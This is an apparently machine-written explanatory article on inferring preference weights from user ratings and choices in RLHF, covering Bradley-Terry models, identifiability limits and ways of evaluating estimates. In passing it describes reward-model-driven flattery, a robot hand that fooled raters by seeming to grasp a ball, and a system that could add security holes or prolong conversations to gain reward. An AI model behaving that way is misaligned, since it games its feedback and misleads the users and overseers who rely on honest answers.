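# Checking preference weights inferred from user ratings when no ground truth exists

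## How ratings are turned into preference weights

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people value from their feedback. A person might give a film four stars, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or tell a robot which of two routes across the kitchen they prefer. A program then uses these responses to infer a numerical description of what that person cares about. Developers of language models depend on preference learning for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model to predict people's judgements of answers and then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

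Many of these systems assume that a person's evaluation is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of the thing rated, such as an answer's length or correctness. The weights, called reward weights or preference weights, measure how much each feature counts for that person. If the assumption holds, the weights explain the person's past ratings and also apply to new cases. Researchers have no ground truth for these weights, meaning no known correct values to compare their estimates with, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

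### A weighted sum of features

Let φ stand for the list of an answer's feature values and w for the list of a person's weights. The linear model puts the value of the answer to that person at

w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

that is, each feature times its weight, all added up. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, describe this as the usual assumption in research on robots that learn from people, where φ might hold the length of a path and its closeness to bystanders.

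Suppose a user rates an assistant's answers from one to five stars, and three features matter, each scored from 0 to 1: correctness, confidence of tone, and flattery. Flattery here means praise or agreement that the user's message does not deserve. If the feature also counted deserved agreement, its weight would reflect both kinds. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three collections of human choices and found that the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival somewhat more often than it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a set of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 among visitors to a public voting site, and 1.5 among annotators from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was deserved.

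Here are five invented ratings, with the values that the fitted model gives back.

| Answer | Correctness | Confidence | Flattery | Stars | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5.00 |

The fit comes from ordinary regression. One writes each rating as a baseline b plus w·φ plus an error, and looks for the b and w that make the total squared error as small as possible:

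minimise Σ (stars − b − w·φ)²

For these ratings, the solution is b = 0.5, with weights of 2.25 stars for correctness, 1.5 for confidence and 0.75 for flattery. The weights are in the ratio 3:2:1, so a wrong answer that is both confident and flattering (C) gets the same score as a right answer that is neither (A).

Five ratings are few for estimating four unknown numbers. If the user had given D two stars instead of one, the fit would have been perfect and the weights would have been 2, 1 and 1, with flattery counting as much as confidence. The actual fit also gives half a star to an answer with none of the three features, a rating the scale does not offer. Regression treats stars as equally spaced and unlimited in either direction. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) avoids that assumption by using only the order of the ratings, not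 the distances between them. Its method takes one robot behaviour from each rating class ("bad", "neutral", "good"), ranks the behaviours by the reward that a candidate function assigns them, and penalises the squared difference between those ranks and the human's.

### Choices between two answers

Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, that in practice almost everyone trains on comparisons between two answers and keeps ratings as secondary data. Sources disagree about which is easier for people to give. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found comparisons easier in some domains, while Kharyal and colleagues cite work in which ratings took less mental effort. They add that a comparison cannot show that both options are bad.

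The standard tool for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the probability of choosing A over B depend on the difference in value:

P(A over B) = σ( w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) / τ ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The temperature τ controls how consistently the person follows their own values. When τ is near zero, they almost always pick the better answer, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable, which is done by minimising −Σ log P(chosen over rejected). This is logistic regression on differences in features, which economists have long used and call binary logit. For a choice among more than two options, *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental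 Design* (2025) uses the multinomial version, in which each option's probability is proportional to e raised to its weighted sum.

When two answers differ in only one feature and τ is 1, the feature's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the user chooses the answer with that feature. Suppose that, over many such pairs, the same user chooses the correct version 8 times in 9, the confident version 4 times in 5 and the flattering version 2 times in 3. The odds are 8, 4 and 2, so the weights are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69. Their ratio is again 3:2:1, although the unit is now log-odds instead of stars. The model uses these weights to predict choices the user has not yet made. If a right answer without flattery is paired with a wrong one with flattery, and both have the same tone, the odds are 8 to 2 in favor of the right answer, a probability of 80%. Between A and C the odds are 8 to 8, or 50% for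 each.

Comparisons cannot determine the baseline, which cancels out of the difference, or the scale, since doubling both w and τ changes no probability. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. In the example, this gives weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and a temperature of about 0.24. The convention cannot represent a user who dislikes flattery and whose weight on it is negative. The ambiguities in scale and baseline are harmless, but mathematicians have proved that responses also leave worse ones.

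*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides a real counterpart to the example. It uses 15,000 pairs of answers, from each of which a crowdworker had chosen the better one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, an authoritative tone, and agreement with beliefs the user had stated or implied. Each feature was scored +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer had more of it. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression with a prior that kept each weight near zero unless the data supported a larger value. A single feature changed the probability of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points, equivalent to a log-odds weight of about 0.24, far below the invented user's weights. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also raised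 an answer's chances. Stated and implied agreement overlapped so much that their separate weights looked unreliable, so the paper reports their combined effect.

The regression picked the preferred answer in 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with roughly 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters. A short list of nameable features can therefore do nearly as well as a large network on this task, but accurate prediction doesn't show that the weights are correct. The weights also come from many people's pooled ratings, so the weight for flattery may not match any one person's preferences.

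Every one of these fits relies on a response model, the assumed rule by which a person's weights produce their ratings or choices. The same data yield different weights under different rules. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that human raters make some errors however obvious the better option is. Under that rule, the invented user's choices imply weights of 2.62, 1.61 and 0.78, and the ratio moves from 3:2:1 to about 3.4:2.1:1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) departs further, questioning the assumption that people who compare two clips of behaviour add up the reward in each. It proposes that they judge how far each clip falls short of the best available course of action, and finds that this rule predicts real choices better.

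Reading the fitted numbers as a person's true weights requires assuming that such weights exist and that the person's choices follow the model, as *The Missing Coefficients* states. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) considers choices that may not follow the model and works out which patterns of choice a Bradley-Terry model can represent. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it yields a simple loss function, and not as a claim that human values are single numbers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise distinguishes the fitted reward, which approximates people's preferences, from the true reward, which nobody observes.

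### What the estimate is supposed to match

The assumption that true weights exist can mean several things, and what counts as a correct estimate changes with it.

The simplest interpretation is that the user has fixed weights that nobody can observe. Kharyal and colleagues assume this in their proofs, where the human has an unknown, deterministic reward function and sorts behaviours into rating classes without error. The only correct estimate is then the user's own weights, up to a choice of units. If star ratings gave a ratio of 3:2:1 and choices gave 3:1:2, at least one estimate would be wrong.

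Psychological research gives reasons to doubt that picture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of work suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked, from whichever considerations are salient. In a preference reversal, for instance, someone chooses A over B but gives B a higher number. If this user works that way, the disagreement between stars and choices need not mean that either fit is wrong, because each set of weights may correctly describe the answers to its own question. A correct estimate then describes how the user responds under stated conditions, including how much the responses vary. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues think a system can defensibly learn from it. They distinguish it from responses with no underlying preference and from variation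 that depends on question wording or option order.

They do not claim that all preferences are like this. The simple picture is a fair approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable attitudes, and use an interface that does not distort them. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably meet these conditions. In the running example, the approximation seems safer for correctness than for flattery. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if interaction helps to construct preferences, an assistant in daily use helps to produce the signals it is fitted to. For example, if an assistant compliments its users for a year, the weight inferred for compliments might rise.

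Ratings may also be honest and stable but mistaken. Suppose the user learns that answer C, which they gave three stars, was false, and wishes they had given it one. On the reflective view, the target is what the user would endorse with better information and more thought. The correct weight on flattery might then be zero even though every rating so far implies a positive one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss proposals of this kind and regard them as a partial solution. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that confirms their misconception to one that corrects it. Inferring the endorsed weights from ratings therefore requires a response model that separates a person's errors from their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating errors as the product of limited time and attention, so that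 judgements made after longer deliberation count for more. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on a theory of error that has to come from somewhere other than the ratings.

Finally, there may be no single fixed set of values to recover. One reason is incommensurability, where two options are good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they are not equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a materially secure country without political freedom. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that preference data cannot reveal a person's values in such cases, because the person has no preference between the options. The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish this from indifference, since it represents both as a 50% chance of choosing A over C. Yet an indifferent user would choose A if its tone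 became slightly more confident, whereas a user who cannot compare the two might still be unable to choose. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, but left those comparisons out of the data. Adding such an option would not be enough anyway, because respondents would have to tell incommensurability from uncertainty and from indifference, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out.

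People's values also change, sometimes under the influence of the system that learns them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what it would mean to serve a person whose preferences shift, and finds that each either tolerates undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. Anyone who accepts these arguments will not count a single list of weights as a correct estimate. They will want a range of weights, a partial ordering that leaves some pairs open, or weights tied to a date and context. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that a single reward function can be adequate in narrow settings where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as correctness against verbosity in mathematics homework. A single list of weights is therefore reasonable for the invented user's questions about homework, but that reasoning doesn't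 extend to advice on a divorce.

### Three ways to score an estimate

Researchers can judge the quality of an estimate using three families of measures, which Wilde and Alonso-Mora described for robotics. Here, ŵ denotes the estimated weights and w the true weights.

Measures of distance compare the two lists of numbers directly. A common one is alignment, the cosine of the angle between them:

alignment = (ŵ·w) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w‖)

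Alignment is the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, and it equals 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. Another measure is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the weights. If the user's true weights were 2, 1 and 1, an estimate of 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 would have an alignment of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.125.

Measures of reward ask instead what happens when a system acts on the estimate. The central one is regret, the value a person loses because the system used ŵ in place of w:

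regret = w·φ(best answer under w) − w·φ(answer chosen under ŵ)

Suppose the assistant has two correct drafts. One is fairly confident (0.8) and free of flattery, and the other is hesitant and fully flattering. The confident draft scores higher under the estimated weights, 3.45 to 3, but the flattering one scores higher under the true weights, 3 to 2.8, so the regret is 0.2 stars. If the drafts had differed only in correctness, the same faulty estimate would have picked the right one, and the regret would have been zero. Regret depends on which options are available, while the distance between the estimated and true weights does not, so the two measures can disagree, as simulations have confirmed.

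Measures of prediction compare the estimate with what the user does. One keeps back some of the responses, fits the weights to the rest, and counts how often the fitted model picks the option that the user picked, or adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the user's actual choices:

log-likelihood = Σ log P(observed choice, given ŵ)

In the comparison between an unflattering right answer and a flattering wrong one, the model gave the right answer an 80% chance of being picked. It scores −0.22 if the user picks the right answer and −1.61 if the user picks the wrong one. A model that gave each answer a 50% chance would score −0.69 either way.

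The formulas for distance and regret include the true weights w, but the formula for prediction does not, so only prediction can be computed directly for a real user. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call such measures indirect and note that they depend on which questions are in the test set. Showing the user the system's behaviour and asking how good it is can give some evidence about regret, but the answer is one more response, and it has to be interpreted with the same uncertain response model as the ratings. Christiano and colleagues did something similar. They could score the system exactly in tasks with a known reward, and they relied on a person's judgement of the result for goals without one, such as a backflip.

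Distance and regret also assume that a true w exists. If users construct their preferences when asked, w is specific to each question, and so is any distance from it. If some of their values are incommensurable, no single w exists. Predictive accuracy can be measured in either case because it depends only on what people do. On the reflective view, this is a drawback, because a model that predicts three stars for answer C is scored as correct even if the user who gave that rating would now give it one star.

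## What ratings can and cannot determine in theory

Two different lists of weights sometimes predict all of a user's responses of one kind equally well, so collecting more of those responses cannot show which list is right. Weights are identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine them uniquely. Mathematicians can often prove whether weights are identifiable before users give any ratings. Most of these proofs assume that the response model is correct, so they describe the best case.

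### When ambiguity is harmless

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out the ambiguity that several kinds of feedback leave about a reward function, which gives a numerical value to everything a system might do. A list of weights defines one such function.

Let R* be a person's true reward function, and let f be the rule that turns a reward function into data. If the data are choices between answers, f(R*) is a table that gives, for every pair of answers, the probability that the person picks one over the other. With unlimited data, a good learning method finds a function R′ that would produce the same table, f(R′) = f(R*), but R′ may not be R*. The rule f sorts all reward functions into equivalence classes, which are groups whose members produce identical data.

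Now let g be the rule that turns a reward function into the result someone wants, such as the best of several drafts. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Every function in a group must lead to the same result. Whether this holds depends on the use as well as the data, so the same set of choices can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

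Comparisons between answers don't determine the baseline, a constant added to the value of every answer. This doesn't matter for an assistant that picks the best of three drafts, because the constant doesn't change which one is best. It does matter if the assistant can also stay silent and silence has a value of zero. Constants of 0 and −2, for example, both fit the user's choices between answers. With a constant of 0, a wrong but confident answer is worth 1.39, the invented user's log-odds weight for confidence, so it is better than silence. With a constant of −2, the same answer is worth −0.61, so the assistant should say nothing.

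Comparisons also cannot determine the overall size of the weights when the temperature is unknown. That size does not affect one user's ranking of drafts, but it matters when an assistant adds up the values of two people, such as a couple who want one holiday plan. If one of them picks plan X four times in five and the other picks plan Y four times in five, the total favours whichever of them has the higher temperature, and their choices do not reveal who that is.

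### The spacing of the stars

Regression assumes that the stars are equally spaced, but people may not use them that way. Without that assumption, only the order of the ratings is informative, and widely different preference weights can fit the same order.

The user's five ratings put E first, then B, then A and C together, then D. Any positive weights give this order if the weight on correctness equals the combined weights on confidence and flattery. The ratios 3:2:1 and 3:1:2 both meet this condition and reproduce the ratings perfectly, although the second swaps the weights on confidence and flattery. Under 3:2:1, the values of D, A, B and E are 1, 3, 5 and 6, so the step from four stars to five is half as big as the step from three to four. Under 3:1:2, the values are 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the top step is twice as big as the one below it.

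If the user rated all eight combinations of the three features, the order would show that confidence counts for more than flattery, but not by how much. Weights of 3:2:1 and 5:3:2 for correctness, confidence and flattery put the eight combinations in the same order, but they can rank drafts differently when the features are graded. For example, one correct draft might have a confidence of 0.6 and no flattery, while another is hesitant and fully flattering. The confident draft scores higher with 3:2:1, and the flattering draft scores higher with 5:3:2.

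Choices can reveal how far apart options are in value, as well as their order, when people make errors in a particular pattern. Skalse and colleagues prove this for the Bradley-Terry model, where errors become rarer as the difference in value grows, so the error rate measures the difference. They also prove that if a person always picks the better option, the choices reveal only the order. As they point out, the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a user picks the worse answer one time in five, however far apart the two answers are, the choices again reveal only the order.

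Gambles offer a way to learn the spacing from people who make no errors. One could ask the user to choose between answer B and a coin toss that gives either E or A. Under 3:2:1, B is worth 5 and the toss is worth 4.5 on average, so the user should take B. Under 3:1:2, B is worth only 4, so the user should take the toss. This method adds the assumption that the user judges gambles by their average value.

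Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, if each resolves some ambiguity that the other does not. Choices and rating classes plausibly meet this condition, because choices with a known form of noise determine the ratios of the weights, and a label such as "bad" indicates that an answer falls below some standard.

### Comparing clips of behaviour

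Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents often ask people to compare clips that last several steps. The usual response model, in which people add up the reward in each clip, is called partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves, for three situations, that even unlimited comparisons from people who follow this model may not determine which behaviour is best, let alone the exact rewards.

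Comparisons can fail to identify the better choice even when people make no errors. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. The gamble is better, with an average gain of 0.5, but if the win were worth 9, playing safe would be better. Someone who compares clips of the outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. The same problem can arise without chance. If one route takes a single step that loses 10 points and another takes two steps that lose 4 each, the longer route is better. If its steps lose 6 each, it is worse. People who see one step at a time prefer the step that loses fewer points, which belongs to the longer route in both cases.

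The constant that cancels out of comparisons is also a problem in tasks that can end early, whether or not people make errors. An agent that loses a point at every step hurries to its goal, but if a constant turns that loss into a gain of a point per step, its best plan is never to arrive. Comparisons between clips of equal length are consistent with both versions. In the paper's experiments, the partial-return model performed catastrophically in such tasks without a special correction. For an assistant, adding half a star to every answer doesn't change which draft it chooses, but if it maximises the total number of stars over a conversation, the extra half star gives it a reason to keep the user talking.

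Finally, comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The best-known applications to language models treat a whole answer as one step. A student's choices between single answers therefore don't show whether the student would accept a less satisfying answer today, such as a hint instead of a solution, in return for understanding more next week. Someone has to supply the discount factor separately, and Skalse and colleagues take it as known.

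The paper's alternative response model avoids all three problems. It assumes that people judge each clip by how far it falls short of the best course of action. Only optimal clips have a shortfall of zero, so the clips that people rank highest show which actions are best. The proof assumes that people follow the model exactly and recognise optimal behaviour, and it applies to the environment in which they watched the agent.

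The guarantee can fail in a different environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y equally often. Rewards of 1 for X and 1 for Y have the same average as rewards of 11 for X and −9 for Y, so data that depend only on the average value of each action cannot distinguish the two pairs. If the action always leads to Y in the new environment, it is worth 1 under the first pair and −9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action. Their theorem also covers the alternative model, because the shortfall from the best action depends only on such averages.

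### Values and errors

All of these results hold the response model fixed and treat only the person's values as unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer when both are unknown. Their argument is about behaviour in general, which includes giving ratings.

They begin by dividing a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. Together they produce the person's behaviour π:

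p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann then let the observer know π completely, so that watching the person for longer would add nothing.

Behaviour cannot rule out any reward function unless the observer rules out some planners. Any reward function, paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs the person's observed policy π, reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Acting on a guess can lead to high regret, because for anything a system might do, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible.

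Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as a planner that ignores its owner's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code, so a program that describes a fitting pair needs only a small addition to describe π. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than π. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum because they need only π and a few extra lines of code. One combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that picks the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

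The explanation that people would find reasonable must also be longer than these for simplicity to pick the wrong pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and argue for this informally. A reasonable account of someone's biases has to include how strong each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Slovic and Tversky asked participants which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, the answers differed, and some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable explanation has to include a position on such points, which the person's behaviour does not determine.

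Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward function. For example, someone who pursues their preferences well behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite preferences and acts against them. The reversed pair is also almost as simple as the original, because reversing both takes very little code.

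Here are four explanations of the invented user's ratings.

| Explanation | What the user values | How values become stars | What would serve the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Correctness, confidence and flattery, 3:2:1 | The user reports the value of the answer | Some flattery |
| Swayed | Correctness and confidence, 3:2 | Flattery adds stars by mistake | No flattery |
| Indifferent | Nothing | The user gives these ratings out of habit | Anything |
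| Reversed | Error, hesitancy and bluntness | The user gives most stars to what they like least | Wrong, hesitant, blunt answers |

Nobody would design an assistant around the indifferent or the reversed explanation, but choosing between the sincere and the swayed one is a real problem. They contain the same number for the effect of flattery and differ only in whether it is part of the user's values or their errors, so neither is noticeably simpler. The same uncertainty affects Sharma and colleagues' finding that agreement with a user's views helps predict which answer crowdworkers prefer. The regression measures the effect of agreement on the crowdworkers' choices, and that effect would be the same size even if the crowdworkers regretted every choice.

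The simplicity part of the argument has a known weakness, which is that a program's length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, but they admit that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language. This objection doesn't affect the one-line proof, which doesn't involve simplicity.

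### Assumptions about errors and beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. The proof applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and would like researchers to find a small set of them that is enough to infer the rest from data.

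Some researchers add assumptions about the errors people make. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that allows for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimates them together with the person's preferences. Another method starts with a model of a planner that is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts it to fit systematic mistakes. A more ambitious idea treats biases as a sensible use of limited thinking power in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this idea as a general solution because it assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

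Other researchers explain a strange rating by what the rater believed. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators who watched the video sometimes thought it had done so when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to the behaviour that the person thought they saw. They use a weighted sum, as in the running example, but keep two lists of feature values:

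rating = w·φ(believed), true value = w·φ(actual)

Suppose the user gives four stars to a confident but wrong answer because they think it is right. This is the same rating they gave B, which is confident and correct, so comparing the two answers' actual features suggests that the user places no value on correctness. But the user believed both answers were correct, so if we compare the features they believed the answers had, the two are the same and four stars is the expected rating.

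If a researcher knows what the rater believed, the ratings determine the weights whenever the believed feature lists span the feature space, meaning that scaling and adding them can produce every possible combination of features. Lang and Forré give an example where the lists don't span the space. A reviewer rates four blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Because the reviewer never believes a hole is present, any weight on security holes fits the ratings, including a positive one, and a system trained on a positive weight would add holes on purpose. Adding a fifth block with a hole that the reviewer notices removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misjudges the earlier block.

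Prior knowledge can replace data in the same way. In another of their examples, a child's ratings of four stories are enough to find the child's weights on four features, including scariness and moral lessons. Three stories are enough if we know that the weight on scariness is the exact negative of the weight on moral lessons. The danger is that the calculation returns a single answer even if this supposed knowledge is false.

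The rater's beliefs have their own identification problem, because many belief models can fit the same feedback. Lang and Forré mention an extreme case in which goodness is the only feature and each rating is the amount of goodness the rater believed was present. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might provide a usable belief model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

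People's preferences also depend on what they believe about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, and someone who expects mistakes will prefer the long one, even if they weigh speed against safety in the same way. In a study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. The paper also proves that, in a simple case where a rater makes no random errors but misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, the maximum loss is ten times δ.

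Evidence for any of these assumptions must come from outside the ratings. Beliefs are easier to check, because researchers can ask users whether they think an answer is correct and compare their replies with the facts. Questions with a known right answer can reveal errors of judgement. A user who calls the flattering answer more accurate when it is less accurate has made a mistake, whatever they value. Experiments that teach people a reward and then ask for their preferences can measure how faithfully people express a goal.

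Flattery itself is harder to test. A researcher could tell the user that the assistant praises everyone and see whether the extra stars disappear. They would disappear if the user had merely been swayed, but also if the user values sincere praise and has just learned that this praise was insincere. Treating the informed rating as the one that counts is a normative assumption. It seems a good one, but its only support is that most people would probably accept it.

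### One set of weights for many users

Developers often fit a single list of weights to choices from many people. A natural aim is to recover the average of those people's weights, but *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the usual Bradley-Terry fit does not recover it.

Suppose that 70% of users slightly like answers that open with a compliment, with a weight of 1, and that 30% hate them, with a weight of −10. The average weight is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so compliments do more harm than good. When two answers differ only in the compliment, the first group picks the one with the compliment 73% of the time and the second group almost never does. That answer wins 51% of all choices, so the fitted weight is about +0.05. The fitted weight would stay positive even if the minority hated compliments more, because they already reject that answer almost every time.

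A population in which everyone had a weight of 0.05 would produce the same 51% on this question, but its average weight would have the opposite sign. The data therefore fail Skalse and colleagues' condition for anyone who wants the average. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Gölz and colleagues that recovering the average is impossible in general. The average makes sense here only because their model gives all users the same noise level, which puts everyone's weights in the same units. As with the couple's holiday, choices alone would not justify using the same units.

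Aouad and colleagues also show that, when the differences in features follow a normal distribution, the usual fit gives the least influence to users with the strongest preferences. The fitted weights are proportional to an average of the users' weights in which each user counts according to p(1 − p), averaged over the questions, where p is the probability that the user picks a given option. A user who is torn, with p at 50%, counts 0.25 on a question, while one who is 99% sure counts about 0.01.

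Their remedy is to assume that users' weights are spread symmetrically around the average. The majority then favours the same answer as the average weights do in every pair, so the average can be estimated by finding the weights that agree with the most choices. This recovers the proportions of the average weights but not their size. In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, where the assumption did not have to hold, the new method reduced the angle between the estimated and average weights from 63 to 41 degrees (an alignment of about 0.75, up from 0.45). Disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The method would still get the compliments example wrong, because there the majority and the average favour opposite answers. A developer who suspects that a minority has intense feelings would do better to ask each user many questions and fit each user's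 weights separately.

### Planning for the worst case

Skalse and colleagues' condition has a yes-or-no answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that it is difficult to check outside simple cases, and that a "no" does not show how much harm the ambiguity could do. They propose to keep every reward function that fits the data, a collection they call the feasible set, and to make the choice whose worst result over that set is the least bad:

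choose x to minimise the largest loss(R, x) over all R in the feasible set

The loss can be regret or the error in an estimate. The smallest possible worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for that purpose. To estimate a single number, one reports the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that fit the data, so the error is at most half the range.

In the demonstration, an invented person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object she meets on a road, and the method estimates how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback are consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the method reports the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback, as most existing methods do, could give an error of up to 1.64. The error bound holds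 but is weak here, because the range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the feedback does not determine which way Alice would rather steer.

The same calculation works for the user's star ratings when the spacing between stars is unknown. If the weights sum to one, the order of the five ratings fixes the weight on correctness at 1/2 but leaves the weight on flattery anywhere between 0 and 1/2. The estimate for flattery with the smallest worst-case error is 1/4, which is off by at most 1/4. Ratings of all eight combinations would narrow the range to between 0 and 1/4, making the estimate 1/8 and its maximum error 1/8.

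Lazzati and Metelli note that the safest estimate may not fit the data at all. Suppose the user either values flattery at 0.75 stars or values it at zero and is merely swayed by it. The midpoint, 0.375 stars, is wrong in both cases, but never by more than 0.375. An assistant built on it would flatter a little less than the ratings suggest, which is a reasonable compromise if nobody can find out more.

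The method protects the user only if the feasible set contains their true reward function, and the response model determines which reward functions are included. A researcher who assumes that star ratings are equally spaced will get a narrow range and an estimate with high confidence, but both may be wrong. If the researcher assumes nothing about how people err, every reward function fits, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no choice can guarantee regret below half of the maximum.

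## Predicting held-out ratings

The proofs above assume that the user follows the response model, which nobody can prove for a real user. But even without knowing the user's true weights, researchers can check how well a fitted model predicts held-out ratings.

### What different splits estimate

If a user has rated 200 answers, a researcher can set aside 40 of the ratings at random and fit the baseline and the weights to the other 160. The model then predicts the 40 held-out ratings, and the test error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Because the split is random, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the error on further ratings from the same user about the same sort of answer.

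The error on the 160 fitted ratings would be too low, because regression partly fits the weights to the noise in those ratings. If a linear model with p free parameters is correct and the ratings contain noise of variance σ², the expected error is σ²(1 − p/n) on the n ratings used for fitting and σ²(1 + p/n) on fresh ratings of the same answers. With ten parameters and twenty ratings, the expected error is 0.5σ² on the fitted ratings and 1.5σ² on the fresh ones. Held-out ratings reveal this gap, which is called overfitting.

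A random split tests only whether the model can predict more ratings for questions it has already seen. If the user rated four answers to each of 50 questions, nearly every question will have answers in both parts. To test whether the weights apply to new questions, the researcher has to hold out all four answers to some of them. Testing whether weights fitted to homework help also apply to travel advice requires fitting them on the first topic and testing them on the second.

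Ratings can also be split by date. Holding out the latest ratings tests whether a model fitted in spring still works in summer. A random split cannot test this because it puts ratings from both seasons in both parts. A higher error in summer could mean either that the user's values changed or that the developer updated the assistant so that its answers combine the features in new ways.

A model for many people should also work for those who gave none of the training ratings. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting these new users' choices from predicting new choices by known raters. Its method trains a network to learn features from many people's choices, then fits a new user's weights on those features to a few of that user's choices. A fair test also has to split the new user's choices, fitting the weights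 on some and scoring the predictions on the rest.

Such a test needs many new users, and more choices from each cannot make up for having few of them. Barreto and colleagues consider m randomly drawn raters who each judge n pairs. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's average loss on this sample differs from its average loss in the whole population by at most

(1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18gm(A/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

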